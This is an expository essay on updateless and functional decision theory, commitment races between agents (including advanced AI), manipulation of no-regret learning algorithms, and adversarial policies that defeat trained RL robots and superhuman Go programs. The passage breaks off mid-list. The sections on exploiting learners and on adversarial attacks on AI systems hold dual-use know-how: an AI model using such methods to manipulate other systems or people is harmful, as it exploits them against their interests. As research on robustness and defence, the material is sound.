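Under causal decision theory, people consider only what their acts would cause. A causal homeowner also conditions on the letter. If she knows that she refuses such requests, she infers from the letter that she certainly has termites. But paying would not remove them, so she keeps her $1,000. Conditioning is therefore not enough to make someone exploitable here. The evidential homeowner loses because, after conditioning on the letter, she also treats her own payment as evidence that the house has no termites.

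| | Ordinary blackmail | XOR blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential | Pays | Pays |
| Causal | Pays | Refuses |
| Functional | Refuses | Refuses |

The evidential homeowner could also protect herself by choosing her policy before any letter came. At that point she would learn nothing about termites from choosing either policy, so she would compare $10,990 with $10,000 and refuse.

Yudkowsky objects in *termite dilemma* that XOR blackmail is not blackmail in the usual sense, because the predictor did not put the termites there and threatens nothing. A causal agent can therefore resist the predictor, but she cannot resist an ordinary blackmailer, who will do real harm if she refuses.

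### Paying to stay ignorant

*Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2024) shows that an evidential agent will even pay to avoid or spoil evidence. In one case, based on Newcomb's problem, a clear box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a reliable predictor expected the agent to take only the opaque box, and nothing otherwise. The agent can pay $1 to stop the experimenters from telling her what is in the opaque box.

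If she learns what the opaque box holds, she will take both boxes, because the clear box then adds $1,000. The predictor will have foreseen this and left the opaque box empty. If she stays ignorant, she will take only the opaque box, because doing so is evidence that it holds the million, and she will probably find the million there. She therefore pays the dollar to stay ignorant.

Like the bettor who pays not to learn which urn was picked, she is paying to protect herself from her own later choice. A functional agent would listen to the experimenters and still take only the opaque box, so she doesn't need that protection. Yudkowsky and Soares calculate that with a predictor who is right 99% of the time, an agent who sees the million and leaves the $1,000 earns about $990,000 on average, compared with $11,000 for one who takes both.

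In Isaacs and Levinstein's main case, John's captors have tossed a coin to decide whether to torture him or let him go. In each of two rounds, a light flashes red for torture or green for release, and the color matches his fate 90% of the time. Whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to make the light show red in any later round, and his captors then erase his memory of the round. He knows he will make the same choice each time.

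If he doesn't pay, a red light means a 90% chance of torture. If he does pay, the red light he sees may be one that he rigged earlier, so it is weaker evidence and the probability falls somewhat below 90%. An evidential agent pays to get this lower probability, although it will not help him and no later decision depends on it. Causal and functional agents don't pay. Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that the calculation relies on a disputed view of how people should reason after memory loss, but the case doesn't require a superhuman predictor.

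### What does it cost to follow the prior?

A person who follows the policy that was best under her prior will sometimes do something she knows is bad for her. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates this with a card game. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob does best by reporting his honest estimate, and he is good at working out how Alice thinks.

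If Alice draws a low card and shows it, she loses nothing. But if her policy is to show low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose $1 whenever she draws a high one, for an average loss of 50 cents. If she never shows her card, Bob always says 1/2 and she always loses 25 cents. An updateless Alice therefore hides a low card, although showing it would save her 25 cents. Sellers who reveal all their test results through unravelling face the same problem, and a seller who stayed silent whatever his results would avoid it.

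The game has the same structure as counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov described in 2009. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, he gives her $1,000 only if he predicts she would have paid after heads. A policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $1,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $450, and one of refusing is worth nothing.

Once the coin has landed heads and the predictor asks for $100, the agent knows she will get nothing in return. If she conditions on the coin, she refuses, whether she is a causal or an evidential agent. An updateless agent pays because she judges the policy by her prior, which gave tails an equal chance. At these stakes, paying is the better policy if the predictor is right more than 55% of the time.

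Demski's *Two Types of Updatelessness* separates cases like counterfactual mugging from ones he calls "all-upside", where updateless reasoning benefits the agent in the same situation in which she decides. In counterfactual mugging, the benefit goes to a version of her who saw the coin land tails, which she no longer believes happened, so the case for paying depends entirely on her prior.

An adversary can exploit this dependence. A policy of paying loses money if the coin lands tails less than one time in eleven, and a dishonest mugger could use a coin that always lands heads. An agent who kept acting on the prior that the coin was fair would pay him $100 every time. An updateless agent can still respond to evidence of cheating, but only if her original prior gave cheating some probability. Her policy could then be to stop paying after a run of heads.

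### The blackmailer already at the door

Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, objects that refusing to pay is absurd once the threat is real. He imagines a woman with a secret that would ruin her if it came out, which she can protect by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer predicts people extremely well but not perfectly, and she is certain that she will never face this situation again. Functional decision theory tells her to refuse, because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz asks how that is relevant when she is already being blackmailed.

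A commenter replied that if the blackmailer is fallible, a functional agent will pay a small enough demand. Schwarz accepts this, but says the problem returns if the blackmailer is reliable enough. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, the agent refuses to pay $1 only if the blackmailer approaches fewer than one refuser in a million. The objection still holds in principle, because an unlucky refuser would be ruined to save $1, though some of the apparent absurdity may come from the difficulty of believing that anyone could be so accurate.

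Both sides can claim that their agents do better. Those who pay do far better among people already facing the blackmailer, but those known to refuse may do better over a lifetime because they receive fewer threats. Schwarz thinks a theory of rational choice should give good results in a wide range of problems, however those problems arose, while Yudkowsky and Soares count a theory's effect on which problems an agent faces. Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its view from neutral premises.

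Another reply is that the blackmailer may predict the victim's choice by imagining her. The person reading the letter might then be only the imagined version, whose refusal stops the blackmailer from sending the real letter. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is real. The reply about the imagined victim seems weaker than the argument about policies, which works even if the person reading the letter is sure she is real.

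Schwarz also suggests deterring blackmailers with something like the obstinacy that Schelling recommends. An agent who would rather see both parties ruined than give in will refuse even if she follows causal decision theory, because she wants to refuse at the time. But this changes her goals to fix a problem with her choices, and it gives no advice to someone who cares only about money.

In the discussion of Schwarz's post, another commenter describes how a person might exploit a functional agent's concern with past predictions. Alice pays Fred the $20 she owes him for walking her dog, then later asks for $9 back. She convinces him that she usually cheats people out of half their pay, and that she paid him in full only because she predicted he would return the $9. Fred compares policies and finds that returning the money leaves him with $11, while refusing would have left him with $10. He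 gives her the $9, even though he already has the $20 and she cannot take it back.

Under his prior, this is a good deal only if more than nine in ten such stories are true. If Alice made hers up, he has lost $9 and gained nothing. A functional agent must therefore judge accurately what other people predicted in the past, which is often hard to check.

To evaluate an act she will not choose, an agent following this theory must suppose that her decision procedure gives an output that is mathematically impossible for it. Schwarz objects that nobody has explained how to assign probabilities under such a supposition, and Soares and Levinstein agree that a full theory is still missing. In the examples above, the problem description supplies these probabilities.

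### Why would two such agents collide?

Refusing threats works well against an opponent who adapts, but badly against one who has also fixed his policy in advance. The standard illustration is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or drive straight. One driver's payoffs might be as follows.

| | The other swerves | The other drives on |
|---|---|---|
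| She swerves | 0 | −1 |
| She drives on | 1 | −10 |

In a game of Chicken, if one driver waits to see what the other does and then responds sensibly, the other can drive on and rely on her to swerve. If she throws out her steering wheel first and he sees it, he has to swerve. Each driver therefore wants to commit before the other. *The Commitment Races problem* argues that agents who care only about consequences tend to threaten anyone who might give in, and to give in to any threat they find credible.

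If both drivers commit to driving on before either can see what the other has done, they crash. Suppose one driver thinks there is a probability p that the other has already committed, and that the other will otherwise swerve. Committing without looking gets her (1 − p) − 10p on average, while swerving gets her −p, so committing is better if p is below 10%. If each driver thinks the other is more than 90% likely to swerve, both will commit and each will lose 10.

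The race depends on what each driver has worked out, as well as on who moves first. A driver who predicts her opponent's move by reasoning about him is in the same position as one who has watched him make it. She therefore has a reason to commit before she has thought very hard. Well-meaning commitments can also conflict. Two agents may each promise to punish anybody who demands more than a fair share, but calculate fair shares with different formulas, and so treat each other's reasonable demands as bullying.

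*The Commitment Races problem* is mainly about advanced AI systems, which might be able to make binding commitments by altering their own code. Humans can rarely make binding commitments. The post's author once resolved to be updateless from then on, and is now glad that the resolution could not be binding.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025 about artificial superintelligence (ASI), proposes a way to make collisions less costly. Each side should commit before simulating the other, and should punish excessive demands only mildly. In its example, two parties each demand 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes beyond 49%, and then a further half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. If each ends up with a share x, then

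x = 49 − 0.5 × (51 − x),

so x = 47. They waste 6% of the pie and avoid a war. The second part of the punishment matters because without it a party could demand 70% and risk nothing, since it would still keep 49% if the other side objected.

The loss grows quickly with the overlap. Under the same rule, two parties who each demand 60% keep 20% each, and two who each demand two thirds keep nothing. Within days, the author reported a possibly fatal flaw. An agent may gain by making an exception for opponents who committed to an ultimatum before they could know about the exception. If enough agents yield to such opponents, issuing ultimatums blindly becomes profitable, and the race starts again.

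Researchers were still working on the problem in April 2026, when the Center on Long-Term Risk published a research agenda on "safe Pareto improvements", which are changes to the way parties bargain that leave none of them worse off. For example, if two drivers in a game of chicken could be relied on to make the same choices as before, replacing the crash with a smaller loss would help both when they collided and make no difference otherwise. The difficulty is making sure that the smaller loss doesn't encourage them to drive on more often instead of swerving.

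### Must an updateless agent avoid learning?

Commitment races suggest a trade-off between learning and strategic advantage. A driver who lets her action depend on what the other driver does can avoid a crash, but she also gives him influence over her. She cannot avoid this influence by learning everything first and then deciding which facts to use, because that decision would depend on what she had learned, so he could influence it too.

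An updateless agent, however, does not need to stay ignorant, because she responds to each fact as her prior self would have wanted. If her policy is to keep driving no matter what she sees, looking at the other car does her no harm. Information should hurt her only if someone deliberately punishes her for having it, which usually harms the punisher too.

This answers the objection that updateless agents must fear information, but it doesn't remove the trade-off. An updateless agent still has to choose in advance how far each action will depend on each fact. Greater dependence lets her adapt but makes her easier to manipulate. The right amount depends on what she expects other agents to be like, so no general rule gives it. Two updateless agents with different priors may choose policies that clash, and neither will abandon hers when she discovers the clash unless her policy already provided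 for it.

The agent also has to decide how much to think before choosing a policy. Suppose the predictor in counterfactual mugging uses the trillionth digit of pi instead of a coin, and counts an odd digit as heads. An agent who hasn't calculated the digit gives odd and even equal chances, and agrees to pay. If she calculates it first and finds that it is odd, she will see no reason to pay. But if she did no mathematics before choosing a policy, she might not understand the offer. Demski asks how many shortcuts for recognising prime numbers she should use if the bet depends on whether some large number is prime, and finds no clear place to stop.

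One compromise is to be updateless about observations but update on the results of calculations. Such an agent would turn down the bet on pi once she knew the digit, giving up some possible gains, but she would never have a reason to avoid thinking. The compromise protects her less well against an opponent who can predict what she will conclude. It also requires a clear boundary between calculation and observation, and philosophers dispute whether there is one.

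### When a new possibility comes to mind

*Embedded Agency* notes that updateless decision theory makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every situation. No real person can do this, because she may assign a probability to everything she thinks of and still meet something she never considered.

Open-minded updatelessness is a proposal for cases where an agent thinks of a possibility she had not considered before. She asks what prior probability she should have given it, had she thought of it at the start, and then follows the policy that is best under this revised prior. She still does not revise her prior in response to ordinary evidence about possibilities she had already considered.

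Suppose Alice plays Chicken, with the payoffs above, against a predictor who moves first. A normal predictor swerves if he expects her to drive on no matter what he does, and otherwise he drives on. Alice plans to always drive on and expects to earn 1. Then the predictor drives on, and it occurs to her for the first time that some predictors might be crazy and never swerve.

If she sticks to her plan, she crashes and loses 10. If she conditions on what she has seen, she concludes that he must be crazy, so she swerves. But a normal predictor who knew that she reasoned this way would also have driven on. An open-minded Alice goes back to the start and asks what probability, c, she should have given to the predictor being crazy. A policy of always driving on earns (1 − c) − 10c on average. A policy of giving way to a predictor who drives on earns −1, because a normal one then drives on as well.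 She should therefore give way if c is above 2/11, or about 18%. She swerves if she settles on 30%, but at 5% she drives on, even though she is now sure that she will crash.

A normal predictor who foresees that she will settle on 30% can exploit this by driving on to make her think of crazy predictors. She will then swerve and lose 1 instead of gaining 1.

Alice can argue that she would have chosen the same policy if she had thought of crazy predictors from the beginning, and that a normal predictor would then have driven on anyway. The normal predictor gains only what he could have gained from a better-informed Alice. Being open-minded also lets her commit early and keep thinking, because a commitment that rested on an oversight will not bind her after she discovers the oversight.

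An agent who chooses her policy in advance may still be manipulated by people who choose what she becomes aware of. Someone could adopt a strange strategy because she has never imagined it, forcing her to add it to her prior. If she gives it enough weight, she will conclude that she should have planned to give in. Opponents would then race to make each other aware of such strategies. Manipulating her this way is harder than manipulating someone who updates on everything, because behaviour she had already allowed for will not change her prior. But it is not clear how much harder, and there is no agreed method for deciding what probability she should have given to something she had never thought of.

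Alice could refuse to revise her plan whenever doing so would let an opponent exploit her. A normal predictor would then swerve. But if 30% of predictors really are crazy, she would lose 2.3 on average by always driving on, compared with 1 by giving way.

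## Can an opponent exploit someone who learns from its past moves?

An updateless agent needs a prior over everything her opponents might do. A player who meets the same opponent many times can instead learn from his past moves, but he can choose those moves to influence what she learns. Unlike a seller who leaves out some of his test results, he may lower his own payoff by misleading her, because each move also affects the current round.

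Suppose an opponent hides a red or a blue ball in every round, and a player earns 1 if she guesses its colour. She guesses the colour that has come up more often so far, or red if the two are tied, and the opponent knows this.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He hides | blue | red | blue | red | blue | red | |
| She names | red | blue | red | blue | red | blue | |
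| She earns | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always red would earn | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Always blue would earn | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

Her regret is how much more she would have earned by playing the best single action every time against the same moves, which here is 3. If she had ignored the record and tossed a coin each time, she would have earned 3 on average. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) shows that an opponent can do this to any learner who doesn't randomise.

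A common remedy is the exponential weights algorithm, also called multiplicative weights. It gives higher probability to actions that would have earned more so far, but never makes any action certain. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and there are k actions, a well-tuned version keeps average regret over n rounds below 2√(ln k/n), whatever the opponent does. With two actions and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 0.017. A learner is "no-regret" if her average regret is guaranteed to shrink towards zero as play continues.

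In the long run, a no-regret learner earns on average at least her maximin value, the most she can guarantee with a policy that ignores her opponent's past moves. This is because she does at least as well in the long run as the best single action would have done against the moves her opponent made, and some single action always does at least as well against those moves as the policy that gives the guarantee. But her opponent might have moved differently against someone who wasn't learning from his moves, and regret doesn't account for this.

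### Teaching her to follow

In Bagwell's game of two firms, each firm keeps normal output and earns 4 if they choose at the same time. But if one firm commits to expanding, the other cuts output and the first earns 5.

He can do even better by committing to expand at random, slightly more than half the time. Cutting output earns her 1 more than keeping it normal when he expands and 1 less when he doesn't, so she will cut. He then earns 5 when he expands and 6 when he doesn't, or about 5.5 on average, while she averages about 2.5. No other commitment earns him more, so 5.5 is his Stackelberg value, the most he can get by committing to a policy before she chooses her best reply.

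The opponent doesn't need to commit to a strategy in advance when he faces a learner. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proves that, under a mild condition on the game, he can get arbitrarily close to his Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner. He plays the same mix every round and waits for her to learn the best reply. She ends up with 2.5 and no regret, because neither action would have earned her more against that mix.

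If she had kept normal output regardless of his record, and he had known it, he would have kept his output normal too and she would have earned 4. She would then be like Schelling's unreachable target and would run the same risk. If he expanded anyway, she would earn only 1, whereas cutting output guarantees her 2.

### A misleading history

Deng and colleagues also show that an opponent can sometimes get more than his Stackelberg value. This is their example with one payoff fixed at 0.1. He picks the row, she picks the column, and his payoff comes first in each pair.

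| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

He would like to play Bottom while she plays Right, but if she expects Bottom she will play Middle. If he commits to playing each row half the time, she is willing to play Right, and he wins 2 and loses 2 equally often. No other commitment does better, so his Stackelberg value is 0.

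Suppose they play 1,000 rounds, and she always picks the action that would have earned her the most so far. He plays Top for the first 500 rounds and Bottom for the last 500.

| Rounds | He plays | She plays | Record at the end (Left, Middle, Right) | He earns | She earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 50, −500, 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 501–550 | Bottom | Left | 0, −450, 0 | 0 | −50 |
| 551–1,000 | Bottom | Right | −450, 0, 0 | 900 | 0 |

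He loses nothing in the first 500 rounds, and they leave Middle with a terrible record. Middle is the right reply to Bottom, but its record takes 500 rounds of Bottom to recover, and by then the game is over. He earns 0.9 per round instead of 0. She has no regret, because no single action played in every round would have earned more than her total of 0.

The same plan works against every "mean-based" learner, meaning one who rarely plays an action whose total past payoff is well below that of the best action. Exponential weights and several other popular algorithms are mean-based, so randomising doesn't protect her from this plan.

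He would find the trick hard to repeat. Left's record now stands at −450 and recovers by only 0.1 per round of Top, so he would have to play Top for 4,500 rounds, losing 2 in each, before she played Left again. He also has to know when the game will end. If it continues and he keeps playing Bottom, she moves to Middle and he loses 2 per round. *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (2026) cites a study of repeated contracts by Guruganesh and colleagues, which found that uncertainty about the length of play can reduce the manipulator's advantage.

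In this game, he doesn't push her below her maximin value, which is also 0. But she misses the 450 that Middle would have earned her in the last 450 rounds.

### Selling to a learner

A seller can take more from a buyer through manipulation. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which a seller offers one item per round. What the item is worth to the buyer varies at random from round to round: half the time it is 1/4, a quarter of the time it is 1/2, and the rest of the time it is 1. A fixed price earns the seller at most 1/4 per round on average, or 150 over 600 rounds.

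The seller can do better by giving the item away for 300 rounds to anyone who bids 1, and then charging such bidders the full 1. The buyer keeps a separate record for each of her three values:

- When the item is worth 1 to her, she bids 1 throughout, since she never pays more than it is worth.
- When it is worth 1/2, she gains 1/2 each time in the first half and loses 1/2 each time in the second. Her record for bidding stays positive until the end, so she keeps buying.
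- When it is worth 1/4, she gains 1/4 each time and then loses 3/4, so she stops at about round 400.

The seller sells at a price of 1 in every round from 301 to 400 and in about half of rounds 401–600, earning 200 in total. With more bidding options, he can take almost the full value of the item, 300, and leave the buyer with almost nothing. At a fixed price of 1/4, which earns him as much as any other fixed price, the buyer would have kept 150.

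Braverman and colleagues argue that continuing to pay 1 for something worth 1/2 is obviously absurd only to someone who knows the seller's plan, because a buyer can't tell whether the high price is the new norm or an anomaly.

Refusing to bid above her value would help her only partly, because in this example the seller could still earn about 0.29 per round by lowering his minimum price over time. Braverman and colleagues' full remedy builds on another of her mistakes. When the item was worth 1/2, she would have done better to copy what she did when it was worth 1/4, and stop at round 400. They construct a learner who also has no regret about failing to act as if her value were lower. On average, a seller can't earn more from this learner than he would by charging the best fixed price. This is because she never wishes she had acted on a different value, just as a bidder in a truthful auction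 never gains by misreporting hers, and no truthful auction with one buyer earns more than the best fixed price.

*Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends the seller's trick to several mean-based buyers. *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (Zhao, 2026) gives a simpler defence that works with any no-regret algorithm. The bidder learns a single rule that sets what share of her possible values gets each bid, with higher bids for higher values, instead of keeping a separate record for each value. If all bidders do this, the auctioneer's long-run average revenue can't exceed that of the best one-off auction, even if he changes the format every round within broad limits.

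The danger also exists in practice, since Nekipelov and colleagues found that most advertisers' bids on Bing were consistent with no-regret learning.

### Swap regret

Ordinary regret did not reveal the manipulation in the 1,000-round game because it compares the learner's result only with what a single action would have earned if played in every round. Swap regret is how much more the learner would have earned by following the best rule of the form "whenever I played this, I should have played that".

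| She played | His moves in those rounds | She earned | Left instead | Middle instead | Right instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left (550 rounds) | 500 Top, 50 Bottom | 0 | 0 | −450 | 0 |
| Right (450 rounds) | 450 Bottom | 0 | −450 | 450 | 0 |

Her swap regret is 450, because she would have gained that much by playing Middle every time she played Right. A learner who avoids swap regret in effect keeps a separate record for each action, covering only the rounds in which she played it. When she first tries Right, its record is empty, so a single round of Bottom is enough to put Middle ahead. His plan then fails because she soon switches to Middle.

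Deng and colleagues prove that no opponent can average more than his Stackelberg value in the long run against a learner with no swap regret. We can see why by grouping the rounds by the learner's action. In each group, the opponent's moves average out to some mix, and her action must be close to a best reply to that mix, or she would have swap regret. He therefore earns about what he would have earned by committing to that mix, which can't exceed his Stackelberg value. The same limit then applies to his average over all groups.

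*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves a converse, that if a learner's swap regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, an opponent in some game can beat his Stackelberg value by a steady amount per round. Ordinary no-regret learning is enough to hold the opponent to that value in zero-sum games and in games where the learner has only two actions. With two actions, the only swap that ordinary regret doesn't cover is exchanging them, and its gain is the sum of the gains from always playing one and always playing the other. For the ball guesser, that sum is 3 + 3 = 6.

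This protection can take many rounds to work. In an example of Hartline's, the opponent earns 1 if he plays Up while she plays Left, and nothing otherwise. She earns a small amount, say 0.01, if she plays Right against Up, and nothing otherwise. His Stackelberg value is 0, because she should always play Right. But if he plays Up every round and she still plays Left half the time, he earns an average of 0.5 per round, while her average swap regret is only 0.005. The bound given above for exponential weights doesn't fall below 0.005 until about round 111,000.

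Capping the opponent at his Stackelberg value doesn't guarantee the learner a good result either. In Bagwell's game, a learner with no swap regret still ends up with 2.5. If both firms learned this way, they would settle on normal output and earn 4 each, but the first firm could then gain 1.5 by giving up learning and repeating its Stackelberg mix. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) shows that both players are content to keep using such algorithms only if each already gets close to their own Stackelberg value.

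### Which learners resist manipulation?

In *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2024) compare learning algorithms by the "menu" each one offers an opponent, which is the set of long-run patterns of joint play the opponent could bring about. The opponent picks the pattern he likes best, and the learner doesn't know his payoffs. They call an algorithm Pareto-optimal if no other algorithm does at least as well for the learner against every kind of opponent and better against some.

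Exponential weights fails this test in some games, but every algorithm with no swap regret passes it. All algorithms with no swap regret have the same menu, which is contained in the menu of every no-regret algorithm. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024) concludes from this that an opponent facing a no-swap-regret algorithm can do no better in the long run than repeat their Stackelberg mix.

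The smallest menu isn't always the best one for the learner. Infinitely many other algorithms are also Pareto-optimal and give opponents more options. In some contract problems, both sides gain when the learner uses an algorithm that the opponent can manipulate. A learner who has a good idea of what her opponent wants may therefore do better by giving him more options.

Researchers have proposed several versions of swap regret for games where players have private information or move several times, such as auctions and poker. In *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025) introduce profile swap regret and prove that keeping it low is necessary and sufficient to resist manipulation in such games. They also give an efficient algorithm that keeps it low. An opponent's total gain from manipulating the algorithm grows no faster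 than the square root of the number of rounds, so the average gain per round approaches zero.

Algorithms that protect a single learner from manipulation don't always protect a group of learners. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) considers sellers whose pricing algorithms face a strategic marketplace owner. Even if every seller's algorithm has no swap regret, the owner may gain by manipulating them together. The paper gives algorithms that prevent this if all the sellers adopt them, but these algorithms have to compute a Nash equilibrium in every round. No efficient algorithm can prevent such manipulation in general unless Nash equilibria can be computed efficiently.

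In games without spending limits, a player who makes the best reply to calibrated forecasts of her opponent's moves has low swap regret, so she performs well and is protected from manipulation. According to *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026), calibration still prevents manipulation when players have spending limits, but it no longer ensures low regret.

### Safety against profit in poker

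In a two-player zero-sum game, a player can ignore her opponent's past moves and play an equilibrium policy, which guarantees her maximin value. But she may gain little against a weak opponent. Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors, where a win earns 1 and a loss subtracts 1, her opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each.

| Her policy | Earns against him | Worst-case loss per round |
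|---|---|---|
| Each move equally often | 0 | 0 |
| Always paper | 1/4 | 1 |
| Always paper with probability 2/3, otherwise the equal mix | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| Paper 2/3 of the time, rock 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

The last two policies earn the same against him, but the last one halves the risk. It drops scissors, which does badly against him, and uses rock to guard against an opponent who answers paper with scissors.

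*Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) gives a general way to find such policies, called restricted Nash responses. The player solves a modified game in which her opponent must follow her model of him with probability p and otherwise plays freely. She plays an equilibrium policy at p = 0 and the best response to her model at p = 1. In the example, any p between 2/3 and 8/9 produces the last policy in the table. The paper proves that a restricted Nash response earns at least as much against the model as any policy with an equal or smaller worst-case loss.

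They tested the method in two-player Texas hold'em against existing poker programs. The winnings below are in thousandths of a small bet per hand. A player who always folds loses 750.

| Opponent | Best response to its model | Restricted response | Near-equilibrium play |
|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | 85 | 36 |
| A80 | 1,048 | 293 | 41 |
| A60 | 2,170 | 582 | 93 |

Johanson and colleagues set the worst-case loss of each restricted response to about 100, measured in a simplified version of the game. With this limit, the restricted responses won less than 30% of the possible winnings against the two weakest programs, but still at least six times as much as near-equilibrium play.

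The best responses did badly against opponents they were not designed for. The one built to beat A60 lost 701 per hand to A80, while the restricted response to A60 never lost more than 45 to any program. Averaged over all eight opponents, five of the seven best responses lost money, while all seven restricted responses made money. But only four of the restricted responses beat the near-equilibrium program's average of 56, so a player who has little idea which opponent she will face gains little from using one.

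The method also needs a good model of the opponent, and the models used typically came from watching an opponent play five million hands. An opponent who knows that a player is building a model can feed it false data. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) addresses this with a program that starts from equilibrium play and departs from it only when the opponent's habits clearly differ from equilibrium. Before using a new policy, the program calculates the most that any opponent could win against it, and rejects the policy if that amount exceeds a fixed limit. The limit therefore holds even if the model is wrong, but the calculation is exact only in games small enough to search completely.

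In Leduc hold'em, a miniature form of poker, one restricted response based on a perfect model made 46% of the best response's gain with 6% of its worst-case loss. Li and Huang also tried an opponent that, like the one in the 1,000-round game, pretended to be weak and then played the best response to whatever the program had learned. The program lost 0.009 chips per hand overall with a budget of 0.15 chips per hand, compared with 1.25 without a budget.

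Because of that safety, the program missed most of the profit available from weak opponents. Across 24 of them, it was earning 0.209 chips per hand by the end of 800 hands, while a player who knew each opponent's policy would have earned 1.169. Much of the shortfall arose because the program waited for evidence before exploiting an opponent. If an opponent takes some action 28% of the time instead of 10%, the program needs around 1,000 observations to be sure of the difference, but 800 hands provide only tens of observations of each kind of situation. Of 12 opponents with many small weaknesses and no large one, the program had begun to exploit one within 800 hands, five within 2,400 and seven within 5,000.

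## What happens when learning systems are denied the observations an opponent controls?

The poker program's safety check is practical only in small games. A cruder protection is to stop a learner from seeing whatever its opponent controls. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) tried this on simulated robots in *Adversarial Policies*. A robot that had been losing most of its games to one opponent then won nearly all of them.

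In the game You Shall Not Pass, two humanoid robots start face to face. The runner wins if it reaches a finish line, and the blocker wins if it doesn't. Each robot is controlled by a neural network that takes as input the position, velocity and contact forces of the robot's own joints and the positions of its opponent's joints. Another team had already trained these networks by self-play, in which each robot practises against earlier versions of its opponent. Training took 680 million to 1,360 million timesteps, depending on the game.

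Gleave and colleagues froze the runner's network and trained a new blocker to beat it. The new blocker could play the runner without limit but could not see inside its network. It trained for 20 million timesteps, less than 3% as many as the runner. It never learned to block or even stand up. It dropped to the ground and lay there contorted, and the runner fell over without being touched. It won 86% of games, compared with 47% for an ordinary blocker.

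Blockers that moved at random, or not at all, won less than 1% of games, so the adversary must have found body positions that are particularly bad for this runner, rather than merely behaving strangely.

### The masked runner

To find out how the adversary was winning, Gleave and colleagues masked the blocker's position in the runner's input, replacing it with a fixed value typical of the start of a game. They left the runner's network unchanged.

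| | Loses to the ordinary blocker | Loses to the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Sighted runner | 47% | 86% |
| Masked runner | 78% | 1% |

The runner loses 31 fewer games in 100 against an ordinary opponent when it can see the blocker than when the blocker is masked, but 85 more against the adversary. If the runner could meet either opponent, the mask would reduce its overall losses once more than about 27% of its opponents were adversaries. If it used the mask in a random third of its games, it would lose about 57% of its games against either opponent.

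Gleave and colleagues contrast the result with Good's theorem. The rule that extra information is safe in two-player zero-sum games covers only optimal players, so the result does not contradict it. The runner was not optimal, because self-play had trained it to use the blocker's position in ways that succeeded against its training partners. If the runner and its partner had been in equilibrium, no new blocker could have done better against the runner than the partner did, so the adversary's success proves that they were not.

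The 1% figure comes from a diagnostic test and does not measure how well the mask works as a defence. Gleave and colleagues wanted to know whether the adversary was winning by getting in the way, in which case blinding the runner would not have helped. They therefore reused the adversary they had trained against the sighted runner. An adversary trained against the masked runner could exploit other weaknesses, and the table already shows one, because the ordinary blocker beats the masked runner 78% of the time. Against its worst opponent, the masked runner therefore loses at least 78% of its games, and the sighted runner at least 86%. The mask may reduce the worst-case loss slightly or not at all.

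It is also uncertain how much masking hurts a runner against ordinary opponents. The masked runner lost 78% of its games to an ordinary blocker, but it had been trained without the mask. A runner trained with the mask from the start might lose fewer.

### Training against the adversary

Gleave and colleagues also tried a defence that keeps the information. They trained the runner further against the adversary, which cut its losses to that opponent from 87% to about 10% of games, but it no longer played well against the ordinary blocker. Training it against both opponents kept its losses to the adversary at about 10% and raised its losses to the ordinary blocker from the original 48% to 57%. Against these two opponents, that is much better than wearing the mask a third of the time.

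New adversaries trained against the improved runners won at least as often as the original adversary had, but they did it by lying down where the runner would trip over them. Gleave and colleagues find this encouraging, because the new adversaries could no longer win by appearance alone.

Their other games gave mixed results. In sumo wrestling a robot loses as soon as it falls, so the adversary can't lie down. It learned instead to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games, but two others did better against it than against ordinary opponents. Adversaries did much worse when the wrestlers had four-legged bodies, whose joint positions take 15 numbers to describe instead of 24. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a victim is more vulnerable the more of its input an opponent controls. But a four-legged body is presumably also harder to topple, so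 this comparison is only weak evidence.

### Opponents that cannot be masked

Masking the opponent is impossible in some games. A Go program, for example, has to see its opponent's stones, because they are half the position. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports adversaries that beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. One of the researchers learned the winning strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

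Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences, none of which removes information:

- KataGo's developer added positions from the attack to its training. The new version never lost to the original adversary, but further training brought that adversary's win rate from 0% back to 92%, using 8% of the computing power spent on the defence.
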